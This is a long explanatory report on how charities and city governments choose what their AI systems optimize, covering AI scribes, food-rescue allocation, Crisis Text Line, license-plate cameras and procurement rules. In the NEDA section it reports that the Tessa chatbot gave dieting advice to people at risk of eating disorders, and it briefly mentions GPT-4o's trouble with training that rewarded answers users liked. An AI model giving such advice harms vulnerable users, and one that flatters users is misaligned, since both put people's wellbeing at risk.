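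This dispute is relevant to ownership because nonprofits are fully involved in it. The insurers' March report lists seven health systems that had announced AI scribes, of which six are nonprofit or public and one, HCA Healthcare, is a for-profit company. The report also cites a fall 2024 survey of 43 nonprofit health systems, in which 45 percent were testing or had deployed software that assigns billing codes by itself. Neither the list nor the survey shows how common such tools are at for-profit hospitals, and the main analysis groups hospitals by how fast their coding grew, not by who owns them.

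Nonprofit hospitals were raising prices quickly before these tools spread. Their inpatient prices for privately insured patients grew 45 percent between 2012 and 2021, compared with 35 percent at for-profits, according to *Commercial inpatient hospital price growth driven by system affiliation and nonprofit-status hospitals*. A nonprofit may spend its surplus on a new clinic instead of a dividend, but it sends insurers the same kind of bill. Insurers are also responding with their own automation. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 Cigna began paying for many complex visits at one level lower unless the notes clearly support the higher level. Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals both lose money under such a policy, so they have the same reason to buy software that writes fuller notes.

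Auditors could settle much of this by checking a random sample of records from for-profit and nonprofit hospitals before and after they installed the same coding tool. If the share of billed diagnoses that met clinical criteria fell at for-profits but held steady at nonprofits, ownership would have affected how hospitals used the tool, even if total revenue rose equally at both.

### Deciding who gets the surplus food

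Unlike hospitals, which get most of their income from fees, many charities depend on donations, and the people they serve pay nothing. 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from stores and other donors, and volunteers drive it to organizations that serve people in need. The dispatchers who chose where each donation went had been sending much of the food to a minority of these organizations.

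Min Kyung Lee and colleagues' 2019 paper *WeBuildAI* describes an algorithm they worked on with the charity to recommend destinations. They asked donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and staff what the algorithm should optimize for, rather than choosing an objective themselves, such as the shortest drive.

Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients for the same donation. One might be a small pantry ten minutes away that had received food last week, and the other a larger shelter half an hour away in a poorer neighborhood. A model learned from a few dozen such choices how much weight that person gave to travel time, poverty, access to food, the recipient's size and its recent donations. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. They then compared how the two versions ranked recipients and chose the one that represented them better.

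The researchers combined these personal models with a voting method called the Borda count, in which each model ranks all the possible recipients and higher-ranked recipients get more points. Participants also decided how much each group's votes should count. On average, they gave 46 percent of the weight to the charity's staff, 24 percent to recipient organizations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors.

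These weights can change who gets the food. In the simplified example below, each group has a single ranking of three recipients, with two points for first place, one for second and none for third.

| Group and weight | Nearby pantry | Distant shelter | Senior center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, 46% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Recipient organizations, 24% | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Volunteers, 19% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Donors, 11% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
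| Score with these weights | 0.84 | 1.40 | 0.76 |
| Score with equal weights | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The shelter ranks first under the participants' weights, but the pantry would rank first if every group counted equally. Staff receive the highest-scoring options as recommendations and make the final choice.

The researchers ran the algorithm on past donations and compared its choices with the dispatchers'. The algorithm sent more food to poorer places with worse access to groceries and spread donations more evenly, without making volunteers drive much farther. Participants also came to see the process as fairer, and staff noticed inconsistencies in their own decisions. Because the comparison used past donations, it doesn't show whether volunteers would have accepted the new routes or whether the extra food would have reached people who ate it.

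The donors gave food and mostly needed someone to take it away, which helps explain why a charity that depends on gifts would give them so little weight. People who give money may look at the total amount of food rescued, but this algorithm decided only where the food went, so 412 Food Rescue could pursue fairness without giving up a number that helps with fundraising. An algorithm that cut the total to reach poorer neighborhoods would have been a much harder test of the charity's priorities.

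### From crisis conversations to customer service

Crisis Text Line, an American charity founded in 2013, connects people in distress with trained volunteers by text message. It uses machine learning to decide whom to answer first. Its analysts compared past messages with what happened next and found that volunteers were more likely to need to call emergency services when a texter named a painkiller such as ibuprofen than when a texter used the word "suicide". The outcome the system predicts is close to the charity's mission, although a call to emergency services is only a proxy for danger.

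In 2018, the charity Crisis Text Line set up Loris, a company that sells software to help customer-service staff handle difficult exchanges. The charity owned part of Loris, and for a time the two had the same chief executive. Crisis Text Line shared conversation data with Loris after removing names and other identifying details, and Loris used the data to develop its product.

Politico reported the arrangement on January 28, 2022. Crisis Text Line argued that the data were anonymous and that its terms of service disclosed the sharing. But a person thinking about suicide is unlikely to read the terms closely before asking for help, and can't easily go elsewhere if the terms seem unacceptable. Three days after the article, the charity ended the data sharing and asked Loris to delete the data it had received.

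The rule against paying out a surplus did little to prevent this, because it restricts only what a nonprofit can do with its own profits. A charity may own shares in a company whose other investors take profits. A member of the charity's board, the researcher danah boyd, wrote afterward that the board had been looking for ways to keep the service funded, and that she had been wrong to support sharing the data. Hoping to pay for more crisis counseling, the charity had supplied data for a product with a quite different aim.

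There is no public evidence that Loris changed how Crisis Text Line ranked its queue or answered messages. The harm was to texters' privacy and trust. But the arrangement also created a risk for the future, because a charity that earned money from its conversations would have had some reason to prefer longer ones or to collect details useful to a customer-service company. People texting for help could not have detected such a change.

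### A chatbot in place of a helpline

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, ran a helpline with a few paid staff and around 200 volunteers. In March 2023, days after the staff won recognition for their union, NEDA told them it would close the helpline at the start of June. It planned to offer a chatbot called Tessa instead. According to NPR's reporting at the time, the staff thought NEDA was punishing them for organizing. NEDA denied this and cited long waits and the legal risk of having volunteers respond to more people in crisis.

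Tessa had better evidence behind it than many chatbots. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues tested it in a randomized trial of 700 women at risk of an eating disorder. At three and six months, women who used Tessa worried less about their weight and shape than women on a waiting list. But Tessa was a prevention program that led people through prepared exercises. The trial didn't compare it with a helpline or test it on people seeking urgent help.

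In late May, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, published advice she had received from Tessa, which included eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day and losing one or two pounds a week. This is ordinary dieting advice, but it can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA took the chatbot down on May 30, two days before the helpline was due to close, and closed the helpline anyway.

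The researchers had designed Tessa to give only prepared answers. Cass, the company that ran it, had since added generative AI, which can compose new ones. NEDA said it hadn't known about or approved the change, while Cass's head said the contract allowed it. Under Hart and colleagues' theory, the right to change the software mattered more than who owned the helpline, and NEDA either didn't have that right or didn't use it.

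Nobody made more money because Tessa, NEDA's chatbot, recommended a diet. The advice probably reflected what is common in the text that language models learn from, and the same product could have failed the same way at a company or a public clinic. NEDA's decision to replace its staff looks more like a choice about money and risk. A chatbot can answer any number of people at little extra cost, and the charity may have thought it safer than a volunteer who might say the wrong thing. But the people who contacted the helpline had no part in that decision, and they bore most of the consequences of a bad answer.

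### Missions, donors and missing owners

None of these charities had shareholders, yet only 412 Food Rescue set out to make its algorithm reflect the views of people it would affect. The three cases are well known because researchers or journalists studied or reported on them, so they can't show how often charities behave in any of these ways. They do suggest that a broad mission can leave open what a charity should do. "Help people with eating disorders" is compatible with a staffed helpline, an online prevention program and a list of useful links. 412 Food Rescue's mission was just as broad, and it became more specific only when people had to choose between a nearby pantry and a distant shelter.

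Donors also don't hold a charity to account the way customers do a company. A subscriber who gets bad answers can cancel, but a donor to a crisis line never sees the conversations and may judge the charity by how many people it reaches. A chatbot can raise that number while making the help worse. The helpline case also shows a gap in the protection Hansmann described, because managers may cut a service to save money or avoid lawsuits even when they can't keep any of the savings.

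The hospital evidence partly supports the idea that revenue matters more than legal form. Doctors at a public university and at a nonprofit health system both billed for more work after adopting AI scribes, and Huang and colleagues found no clear difference between types of owner in the use of machine learning for billing. But nonprofits reported more uses of AI than for-profits did and were somewhat more inclined to use it to predict patients' health risks. Those differences could reflect the nonprofits' missions or the software their vendors supplied. To tell which, researchers would need to know what outcomes the risk models predict and what happens to patients with high scores.

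The people affected also had very different amounts of power. Volunteer drivers for 412 Food Rescue can decline routes they dislike, and the food may then spoil, so the charity has a practical reason to ask for their opinions. People who text a crisis line have no comparable leverage over the service.

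## Who chooses the objective when a city buys its AI?

The eating-disorder charity NEDA said it hadn't known its vendor was adding generative AI to the charity's chatbot. Many American cities run a similar risk because they buy AI they couldn't build themselves. The vendor has often chosen the target variable before the city hears of the product. The city's influence then depends on what it asks for during the purchase and what it can change afterward.

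*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes how seven American cities buy AI. Between December 2023 and June 2024, the researchers interviewed 19 city employees, most of them in technology roles, and read the handbooks, policies and contract templates they could get. Five of the seven cities could not develop AI themselves. The researchers reached the cities through professional contacts, and their sample leans toward large ones. Most local governments are smaller and probably less prepared, since employees in the smaller cities were especially likely to feel behind.

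### From a need to a contract

A full purchase starts when a department has a problem, such as too few housing inspectors. The city publishes a request for proposals, which sets out what it needs, and vendors reply in writing. City employees score the replies, pick a winner and negotiate a contract. Some city councils have to approve every contract, while others don't vote on them. The table shows these steps for the housing department described in the first section.

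| Step | What happens | What the city could settle about the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Need | The department describes its problem | Whether it wants more citations or fewer dangerous buildings |
| Request for proposals | The city lists its requirements | Which recorded outcome the model should predict |
| Scoring | Employees rate the proposals and watch demonstrations | How well each vendor's target variable fits the need |
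| Contract | Both sides agree on price, length and duties | Who may retrain the model, and what the vendor's fee depends on |
| Deployment | Staff start using the system | The score above which an inspector visits |
| Oversight | The city checks results and decides whether to renew | Whether the buildings with high scores turn out to be dangerous |

The cities Johnson and colleagues studied often missed these opportunities. One purchasing specialist showed the researchers how her city had scored an earlier technology purchase. Ten employees each gave every vendor 1 to 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to choose three finalists for a live demonstration.

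With a scorecard like this, a city can choose an objective without anyone discussing it. Suppose one vendor offers the housing department a model that predicts citations, and another offers one that predicts injuries and emergency repairs. The first vendor gets 13 points for its team, 12 for its plan and 14 for its price, for a total of 39. The second gets 12, 12 and 11, and loses with 35. If the scorecard also rated how well the model's target fits the department's purpose, and the first vendor got 4 points for that and the second got 13, the second would win 48 to 43.

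Cities also had to sign contracts before they could use paywalled systems, so they agreed to terms before seeing how the systems behaved. After harms appeared, three employees regretted how they had negotiated a contract. Another city, struggling to reach its vendor, discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls. Both sides usually start from templates their lawyers wrote. The cities' templates covered matters such as data security and data ownership.

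### Ways around the negotiation

Many purchases never go through these steps. In most cities, employees can use a government purchasing card to buy things below a certain price without competition between vendors. A procurement director told the researchers that these limits use price as a measure of risk. That works reasonably well for office chairs, but a $20-a-month chatbot subscription can affect the same residents as a $1 million system.

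Free tools and gifts can escape review altogether. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) describes how the New Orleans police used predictive software donated by Palantir. Because the city paid nothing, the deal didn't trigger the usual checks, and council members didn't know about the partnership. The public found out in 2018.

A city can also join a contract that another government has already negotiated, which is called "piggybacking". This saves months of work, but the city often accepts those terms unchanged. Some AI arrives without any purchase. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft Copilot, an assistant that appeared in software many governments already used.

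The seven cities controlled these routes very differently. In one, an IT director said departments could buy cheap technology with little oversight, and that his office might learn of it only afterward. Another city centrally reviewed anything involving a vendor, including gifts.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities through such alternative routes. They base this on what 19 people told them rather than on a count of purchases, which would be hard to make. One employee believed their city had never bought AI, but colleagues there knew that it had.

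### Price and the questions nobody asked

Cost strongly influenced the cities' decisions. Four employees said they had turned down AI systems as too expensive, and one said staff see themselves as "stewards of residents' tax money". Low prices attracted others, including an official whose city had run a generative AI pilot for $5. But free tools may put privacy at risk. In one city, an employee used a free transcription service that did not properly ask for people's consent, and the vendor could have used private conversations to improve its models.

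Apart from price, cities mostly relied on their usual checks for software, such as whether it was secure, easy to use and compatible with existing systems. These checks are usually based on the assumption that a program does what its developers specified. Buyers of a predictive model need to ask further questions, including whether it works on people unlike those in its training data. One team buying a chatbot never discussed the risk of wrong answers with the vendor. Vendors often didn't mention such basic matters unless the city asked.

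Asking helps only if somebody can interpret the answer. A privacy specialist said she had requested a statistic on how well a model fits its data but couldn't tell whether the result was good. A universal standard couldn't fully solve her problem because, under the threshold rule, the acceptable error rate depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, and a vendor's accuracy figure doesn't include the harm to residents.

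A city's older policies also influenced what its employees noticed. One employee said that her organization's focus on privacy had led her to ask where training data came from and whether people had consented to its use. Employees in cities without privacy or surveillance policies spoke much more favorably about policing technology.

### Separate reviews for AI

Three of the seven cities had set up an AI review outside the formal purchasing process. An employee who wants an AI tool contacts specialists in the IT department, who assess its risks before the city acquires it. They may approve a low-risk tool within a day. For a high-risk tool, some cities add public reporting, regular monitoring or rules for its use. These reviews can cover free and cheap products that never go through the purchasing office.

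The reviewers' power varied by city. In one city whose council had made the review mandatory, an IT director rejected a vendor that called basic information about its model's performance "proprietary". Elsewhere, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards.

Vendors also refused requests for accuracy figures broken down by demographic group. Without such figures, a city can't compare groups as Amsterdam did with Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Some vendors wouldn't let cities turn off new AI features in software already under contract. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but cities found it much harder to give up software their daily work depended on.

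Oversight after the purchase often fell to whoever was willing to do it. One city wanted to know whether its gunshot detectors still worked well, but the vendor provided neither results nor advice on how to measure them, so the staff developed their own metrics. Other employees thought vendors should do this work. A vendor knows its system better than the city does, but it also has a reason not to publish bad results.

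### What vendors disclose when asked

Cities have become more organized since those interviews. More than 600 public bodies now belong to the GovAI Coalition, a group that American local governments formed to share tools for managing AI. The coalition's FactSheet has 23 questions for vendors about their systems. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 vendors and public employees.

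The vendors were best at explaining what their products were for. Twenty-two of the 39 disclosed little or nothing about their training data, which might show a buyer what a model had learned to predict. Twenty-one gave no performance results, although 18 of those named a measure they could have reported. When asked about performance, some vendors cited a business benefit, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in report-writing time. That saving matters to a busy department but doesn't show whether the reports are accurate.

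Vendors said little partly because they treated anything they gave a government as public, since competitors could obtain it through a records request. The coalition also publishes many of the FactSheets in a searchable registry, which encourages vendors to use them as advertisements. Kuehnert and colleagues still think the forms are useful for starting a conversation, and one agency reported that a vendor answered more frankly because it trusted the relationship. Vendors that join the coalition may be more cooperative than those that don't, so the typical vendor may disclose even less.

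British councils have similar problems. *Fault Lines* (2026) reports that officials saw few alternatives to a small number of suppliers, and one described councils as "at the mercy of vendors". Several complained that suppliers responded slowly to requests for features suited to local government. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which studies vendor-controlled early warning systems, argues that purchasing contracts cut off the communication that buyers and developers need to make a system fairer.

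### San Antonio's pilots

San Antonio tried products before committing to them. Emily Royall led the city team that tested new technology for seven years and ran nearly 30 pilots, including tests of AI cameras, chatbots for residents and generative AI for purchasing. A time-limited pilot lets a city measure a system before signing a long contract, which the seven cities often couldn't do.

Royall (2025) recalls in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* that many of the systems weren't designed for a city's working conditions. Image classifiers and similar models that vendors had trained on closed campuses in the Midwest often failed on San Antonio's streets. The article gives no results for individual pilots, so readers can't tell how many products failed or by how much. But a city that relied on the vendor's own test results could have missed this problem.

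When Royall's team in San Antonio put requirements based on its tests into larger purchases, it found that one city had too little influence over the market to get the faults fixed. Royall therefore wants cities to agree on performance standards and then buy together.

If adapting a product would cost a vendor $300,000 and each city's contract brings in a profit of $50,000, the vendor would lose money adapting it for one city. If ten cities insist on the same change, their contracts bring in $500,000, which more than covers the cost. The cities would use the same legal arrangement as piggybacking, but they would negotiate the objective before others joined. A badly chosen threshold in the shared contract would then affect all ten cities.

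### Who may search the cameras

License-plate cameras show how much a vendor's settings can matter even when a city has asked the right questions. Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph passing cars. Its software reads the plates, alerts police to stolen or wanted vehicles, and stores the records so officers can search them later. Who may search those records and how long the system keeps them partly determine whose purposes it serves.

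Mountain View, California, signed a contract with Flock in May 2024. At the start, its police department worked with the company to bar all data sharing outside the state and to require the police chief or a deputy to approve each outside agency's access. California law also prohibits police from sharing this data with agencies in other states.

According to the City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026), Flock turned on a nationwide search setting without the police department's permission or knowledge. Several federal agencies then had access to the city's first camera from August to November 2024. A separate statewide setting opened 29 of the 30 cameras to California agencies that the police chief hadn't approved. The Record's *California city turns off Flock cameras after company shared data without authorization* reports that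 this setting stayed on for 17 months. An advisory board's memo to the City of Berkeley (2026) reports about 600,000 unauthorized searches by more than 250 agencies.

The Mountain View police switched off the statewide setting on January 5, 2026, and turned off the cameras on February 2. The next day, Flock Safety (2026) emailed California agencies that customers control their data and can see every time it is shared. The company acknowledged that some data had been shared out of state and that clearer guidance would have helped. If the sharing settings were as visible in 2024 as Flock says they are now, the police could have found the problem by checking them. But the city says Flock kept no records for the months of federal access, so nobody can establish whether those searches returned any license plates.

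Flock has a commercial reason to encourage police departments to share their cameras, because each department that joins gives the others another network to search and makes the product more useful to them. Detectives benefit from wider searches, while drivers lose privacy. According to the ACLU, a civil-liberties organization, Flock said that 75 percent of its police customers had enrolled in its national search tool, though that figure doesn't show how many deliberately chose to. The commercial incentive also doesn't establish why Flock enabled the setting in Mountain View.

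Flock has changed its rules repeatedly since the federal searches of 2024.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Turned off nationwide search for California agencies |
| June 2025 | Stopped out-of-state agencies from setting up sharing with California agencies |
| July 2025 | Blocked searches in California that contain certain words about immigration or reproductive health care |
| August 2025 | Paused its federal pilots and stopped adding federal users to statewide and nationwide search |
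| December 2025 | Required officers to select a type of offense for each search |
| August 2026 | Cut the default storage period from 30 days to seven, and announced a filter that lets cities limit sharing by type of offense |

Flock's chief executive, Langley (2025), announced the August 2025 changes in *Ensuring Local Compliance*. Langley also admitted that the company had run limited pilots with two federal agencies, Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations, and that some of its public statements had been inaccurate. The filters added in July and December are limited because they depend on what an officer types or selects.

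The shorter storage period shows that a default can stay in place after the vendor has stopped favoring it. A city that records 10,000 plates a day holds 300,000 records under a 30-day rule and 70,000 under a seven-day rule. Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, says that more than 90 percent of searches without a full plate number happen within a week. Existing customers will still keep their current periods, which Langley calls "democratically approved". That may be true where a council debated the question, but a city that accepted the old default will keep storing records for 30 days unless someone changes the setting.

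Flock's software also discards plate readings below a confidence threshold before sending alerts. The August 2026 announcement gives cities more control over sharing but doesn't mention control over this threshold. Langley says people report fewer than nine errors per million alerts, but the true rate could be higher because some errors go unreported.

### Renewing, revising and leaving

Mountain View's council voted unanimously on February 24, 2026, to end its contract with Flock Safety for automated license plate readers, according to the City of Mountain View's *City Council Terminates ALPR Contract with Flock Safety* (2026). The police still considered the cameras useful, crediting them with helping to investigate burglaries and a reported kidnapping, but Chief Mike Canfield said he no longer had confidence in the vendor.

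Other cities kept the cameras on new terms. San Jose scaled back parts of its system in March, according to KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026). Smothers (2026), in *City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras*, reports that Oklahoma City renewed its contract in August despite widespread opposition from residents, but imposed new oversight on the company for the first time.

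San Diego's city council approved the continued use of license-plate readers in December 2025, after nearly six hours of comment and debate on police surveillance, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the police signed a contract that same month for another product, Flock Nova, without taking it through the city's public oversight process, saying it was exempt. In November 2026, the council voted to remove the cameras after several members changed their positions, according to Hindmon and Rusch's *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* (2026).

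Secure Justice, a group that campaigns against surveillance, counts 214 cities and counties that have dropped Flock since 2021, including 90 in August 2026 alone, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). The threat of losing cities may explain some of Flock's changes. But officials in Eugene, Oregon, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, complained that Flock had left cameras running after the cities asked it to turn them off.

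In Route Fifty's *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network* (2026), civil-liberties advocates object that the system can record the movements of people not suspected of a crime. Better settings won't satisfy them, because their objection concerns the city's decision to collect the records at all, which the city makes when it first defines its need.

### What a city controls in a general-purpose assistant

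A plate reader does a few specific jobs, but an assistant such as ChatGPT can draft a letter, summarize a meeting or rank applications. It has no single target variable that a housing department could ask the vendor to replace. The developer chooses the rewards used in training, and changing them can alter the assistant's behavior for everyone who uses it, as OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o showed.

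Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own rules above the instructions of an organization that builds on its model, and those instructions above the requests of individual users. A city can therefore adjust its assistant only within limits the developer set. The table shows how this might work for an assistant in a building-permit office.

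| Part of the system | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | How much to reward answers that users like |
| General behavior rules | Developer | Which requests the assistant should refuse |
| Product built on the model | Vendor | Which model to use, and when to switch to a newer one |
| Instructions | City, within the product's limits | "Answer from the permit code, and send doubtful cases to staff" |
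| Access to data | City | Published rules, but not applicants' files |
| Permitted uses | City | Drafting letters, but not deciding applications |

The company selling the product may not know much about the model inside it. Vendors that build on models such as GPT-4 told Kuehnert and colleagues that they couldn't answer questions about the original training data because they had no access to that information. A city that buys from such a vendor may be unable to get these answers even if it insists on them.

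A city has very little influence over the developer of the AI it buys. If 10,000 city employees used ChatGPT, they would make up about one in 120,000 of its 1.2 billion weekly users. Paying organizations are worth more to OpenAI than free users, and a group of cities might win changes to privacy terms or data storage, but it would be much harder for them to persuade the company to retrain its main model for a permit office.

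The city's own choices still matter a great deal. Precise instructions made a large difference in Zhang and Coston's tests, and a permit office could tell its assistant to put safety risks ahead of easy approvals. Restricting which files the assistant can open can prevent some harms more reliably than an instruction, because it can't reveal data it has no access to.

Limits on use are harder to enforce. Eslami and colleagues warn that staff can use general-purpose models for tasks the city didn't acquire them for. A caseworker with an AI assistant for drafting letters might ask it which of three families to visit first. The city would then have a system for ranking families, with an objective nobody had chosen and no record of how well it worked.

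Even an approved use can contain a hidden threshold. Suppose a city asks an AI assistant to sort 1,000 complaints about buildings into "urgent" and "routine", and the assistant marks 100 as urgent. The vendor then switches to a newer model, which marks 180 as urgent under the same instruction. Inspectors now have to make 80 more visits, or 80 other people have to wait.

A city can check for this by keeping a few hundred old complaints that experienced inspectors have sorted and running them through the assistant after every update. If the new model marks far more of them as urgent, the city can revise the assistant's instructions or ask the vendor to restore the old version. The city can run this test without the developer's training data, but its inspectors need enough time to agree on what "urgent" means.

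## Can procurement rules change what a purchased system optimizes?

A permit office can retest a system on old complaints after an update only if it knows about the update, and the results are useful only if the contract lets the office act on them. Governments in the United States and Europe have begun to put such rights into purchasing rules and standard contracts. Most of these rules cover the system's purpose or the checks after launch, while a few cover the target variable, the threshold or the vendor's pay.

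### Buying a model as making policy

*Procurement as Policy* (2019), by the legal scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, argues that agencies should treat purchases of machine-learning systems differently from other purchases. When a US agency writes a regulation, it usually has to publish a proposal, take public comments and give reasons that a court can review. When it buys a machine-learning system, it follows roughly the procedure it would use for office furniture. Yet someone has to decide which outcome the system predicts and how many false alarms are acceptable for each case it catches. If the agency leaves those decisions to the vendor, Mulligan and Bamberger argue, it has made policy without deliberation, public input or a record of its reasons, and an update to the system can then change that policy again.

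American courts can strike down an agency decision as "arbitrary and capricious" when the agency can't give a reasoned explanation for it. Mulligan and Bamberger think design choices an agency never considered would fail this test. They want agencies to get enough expertise to understand the choices, and to make the political ones visible to the public. They also favor "contestable design", which lets staff see the settings that involve value judgments, challenge them and adjust them over time.

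The argument for a public process is hard to dismiss when a model helps decide who gets a benefit. If a caseworkers' manual required staff to investigate everyone with a 9 percent chance of an error, lawyers and reporters would probably notice, but few of them would find the same rule in a vendor's settings. A public process would be excessive for a spelling checker, and it doesn't guarantee a better system. Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients about Smart Check and then ran the pilot over their objections.

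### Federal rules on use and purchase

In April 2025 OMB, the White House's budget office, issued two memos to federal agencies, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. The White House (2025) presented them partly as a way to fix "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes", so the rules are meant to speed up purchases as well as control them.

M-25-21 is strictest about high-impact AI, whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects and keep monitoring it. According to the National Law Review, they must also train the people who oversee it, offer appeals to those it affects, and stop using it if it doesn't meet the minimum requirements. An agency can waive a requirement but must report the waiver publicly and justify it.

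These duties mostly concern purpose and monitoring. Appeals may also affect the threshold indirectly, because an agency that must answer complaints faces more of the consequences of its mistakes. But the agency still chooses the outcome the model predicts. It could test a health model thoroughly, find that the model predicts spending very well, and never ask whether spending was the right target.

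OMB's M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), comes closer to addressing what a purchased system optimizes. It requires agencies to use test data they have defined themselves when they independently evaluate a system. The data "should not be accessible to the vendor" and should resemble what the system will process in use. An agency that picks its own test cases has to decide what counts as a right answer, which at least raises the question of what the model should predict.

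Contracts must also let the agency evaluate the system regularly, perhaps every quarter. OMB encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor restore the old version if the new one fails. That would solve the permit office's problem. Agencies may offer payment incentives but must first consider whether their metrics are "correctly tied to desired business and mission outcomes". A fee for every citation upheld on appeal would be hard to defend under that wording.

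Many of the other provisions apply only "where practicable", and the memo exempts common commercial products that include some AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. Because of the exemption, agencies don't have to review every office program. It can also cover a new AI feature in software they already own, if the product has substantial uses that don't involve AI.

BSA, a software industry group, has asked the government to use "widely available evaluation methods in lieu of undisclosed, bespoke government standards". This is a reasonable objection, because a company can't design for a standard it can't see. But a vendor that has the test cases can tune its model to pass them. An agency could publish the outcome, the metric and the passing score, and keep only the test cases secret.

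### Contracts for "unbiased" language models

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", reached further into how developers train their models. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the OMB memo on applying the order (M-26-04), allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which includes acknowledging uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas".

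Agencies have to make these terms "material to eligibility and payment", so a vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. The memo covers every large language model an agency procures, except those it gets under a free, open-source license. Agencies decide case by case whether to apply it to other AI models, so it may not affect a conventional model that scores benefit applications. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

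The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a full contract clause. By default, the AI system's responses must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Contractors must test for bias, using pairs of prompts where feasible. A tester might ask for the best case for a tax cut and the best case for a tax increase, then compare how long, warm and heavily qualified the answers are. If a contractor materially fails to comply and doesn't fix the problem in time, the department can withhold payment.

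The truth-seeking requirement also covers ordinary factual errors, so a vendor could lose money under such a clause if its chatbot misstated the minimum wage. The clause doesn't specify how many wrong answers would violate it. The department separately tells its purchasing officials to include minimum accuracy and performance thresholds in their solicitations, but lets them choose the numbers.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the government can use, wrote a standard clause for AI contracts in 2026. It published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March and a second in June. The final version took effect on October 19. The table takes the June terms from Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) and the final terms from Will's *GSA issued an AI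 acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Contracts for AI capabilities | Language models that process government data | Language models the government buys, but not a contractor's internal tools |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles, with diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma | Duty to follow both principles, without that example | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
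| Suspending use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Cost of removing a system after termination | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Contractor pays only after notice and a chance to fix the problem, up to a cap | Contractor pays at most 25% of the order |

Under the final clause, contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful. This is useful, though worse answers could affect many people within that week. The clause also overrides conflicting terms in a vendor's user agreements, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

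The government can still run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase nobody has defined. The reactions quoted in Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) were mostly relieved but wary. Corynne McSherry of EFF worried that officials could use the phrase to reject a vendor over content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital-rights group, thought the final wording left less room for political misuse than the drafts had, but that an official might still be able to "force the hand of a vendor".

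Letting a buyer influence what a model is optimized for has a drawback. An outsider can check whether a model meets a requirement to predict injuries instead of citations, but "objectivity" depends much more on who judges it, and the people judging it change after an election. A developer that sells one model to everybody might also change it for all its customers to satisfy the largest one.

### Duties and model clauses in Europe

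The European Union's AI Act is legislation, so its duties apply even if the buyer doesn't ask for them. It regulates some uses as "high-risk", including systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. A tool like Smart Check would probably count as high-risk.

The Act's article on data requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". This comes closer to addressing the choice of target variable than anything in the American memos. A developer that used medical spending to stand for illness would have to record that assumption and be ready to defend it. The Act is vaguer about errors. It requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", which the developer must declare, but it doesn't set a number or specify where the operator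 should put the threshold.

Public bodies that use a high-risk system have their own duties. They must assign trained people to oversee it, monitor how it works, keep its logs and register its use in an EU database. They must tell people when it helps make decisions about them, and those people can ask for an explanation. Before first using the system, a public body must also assess its effects on fundamental rights. The assessment must cover who could be harmed, how staff will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong.

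An organization takes on the developer's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or uses an ordinary AI system for a high-risk purpose. For example, a welfare office could take on these duties by using its letter-writing assistant to rank benefit claims. The rule discourages casual reuse, but it may also make a small council reluctant to replace a bad optimization target itself, because correcting the model could create more legal work than leaving it alone.

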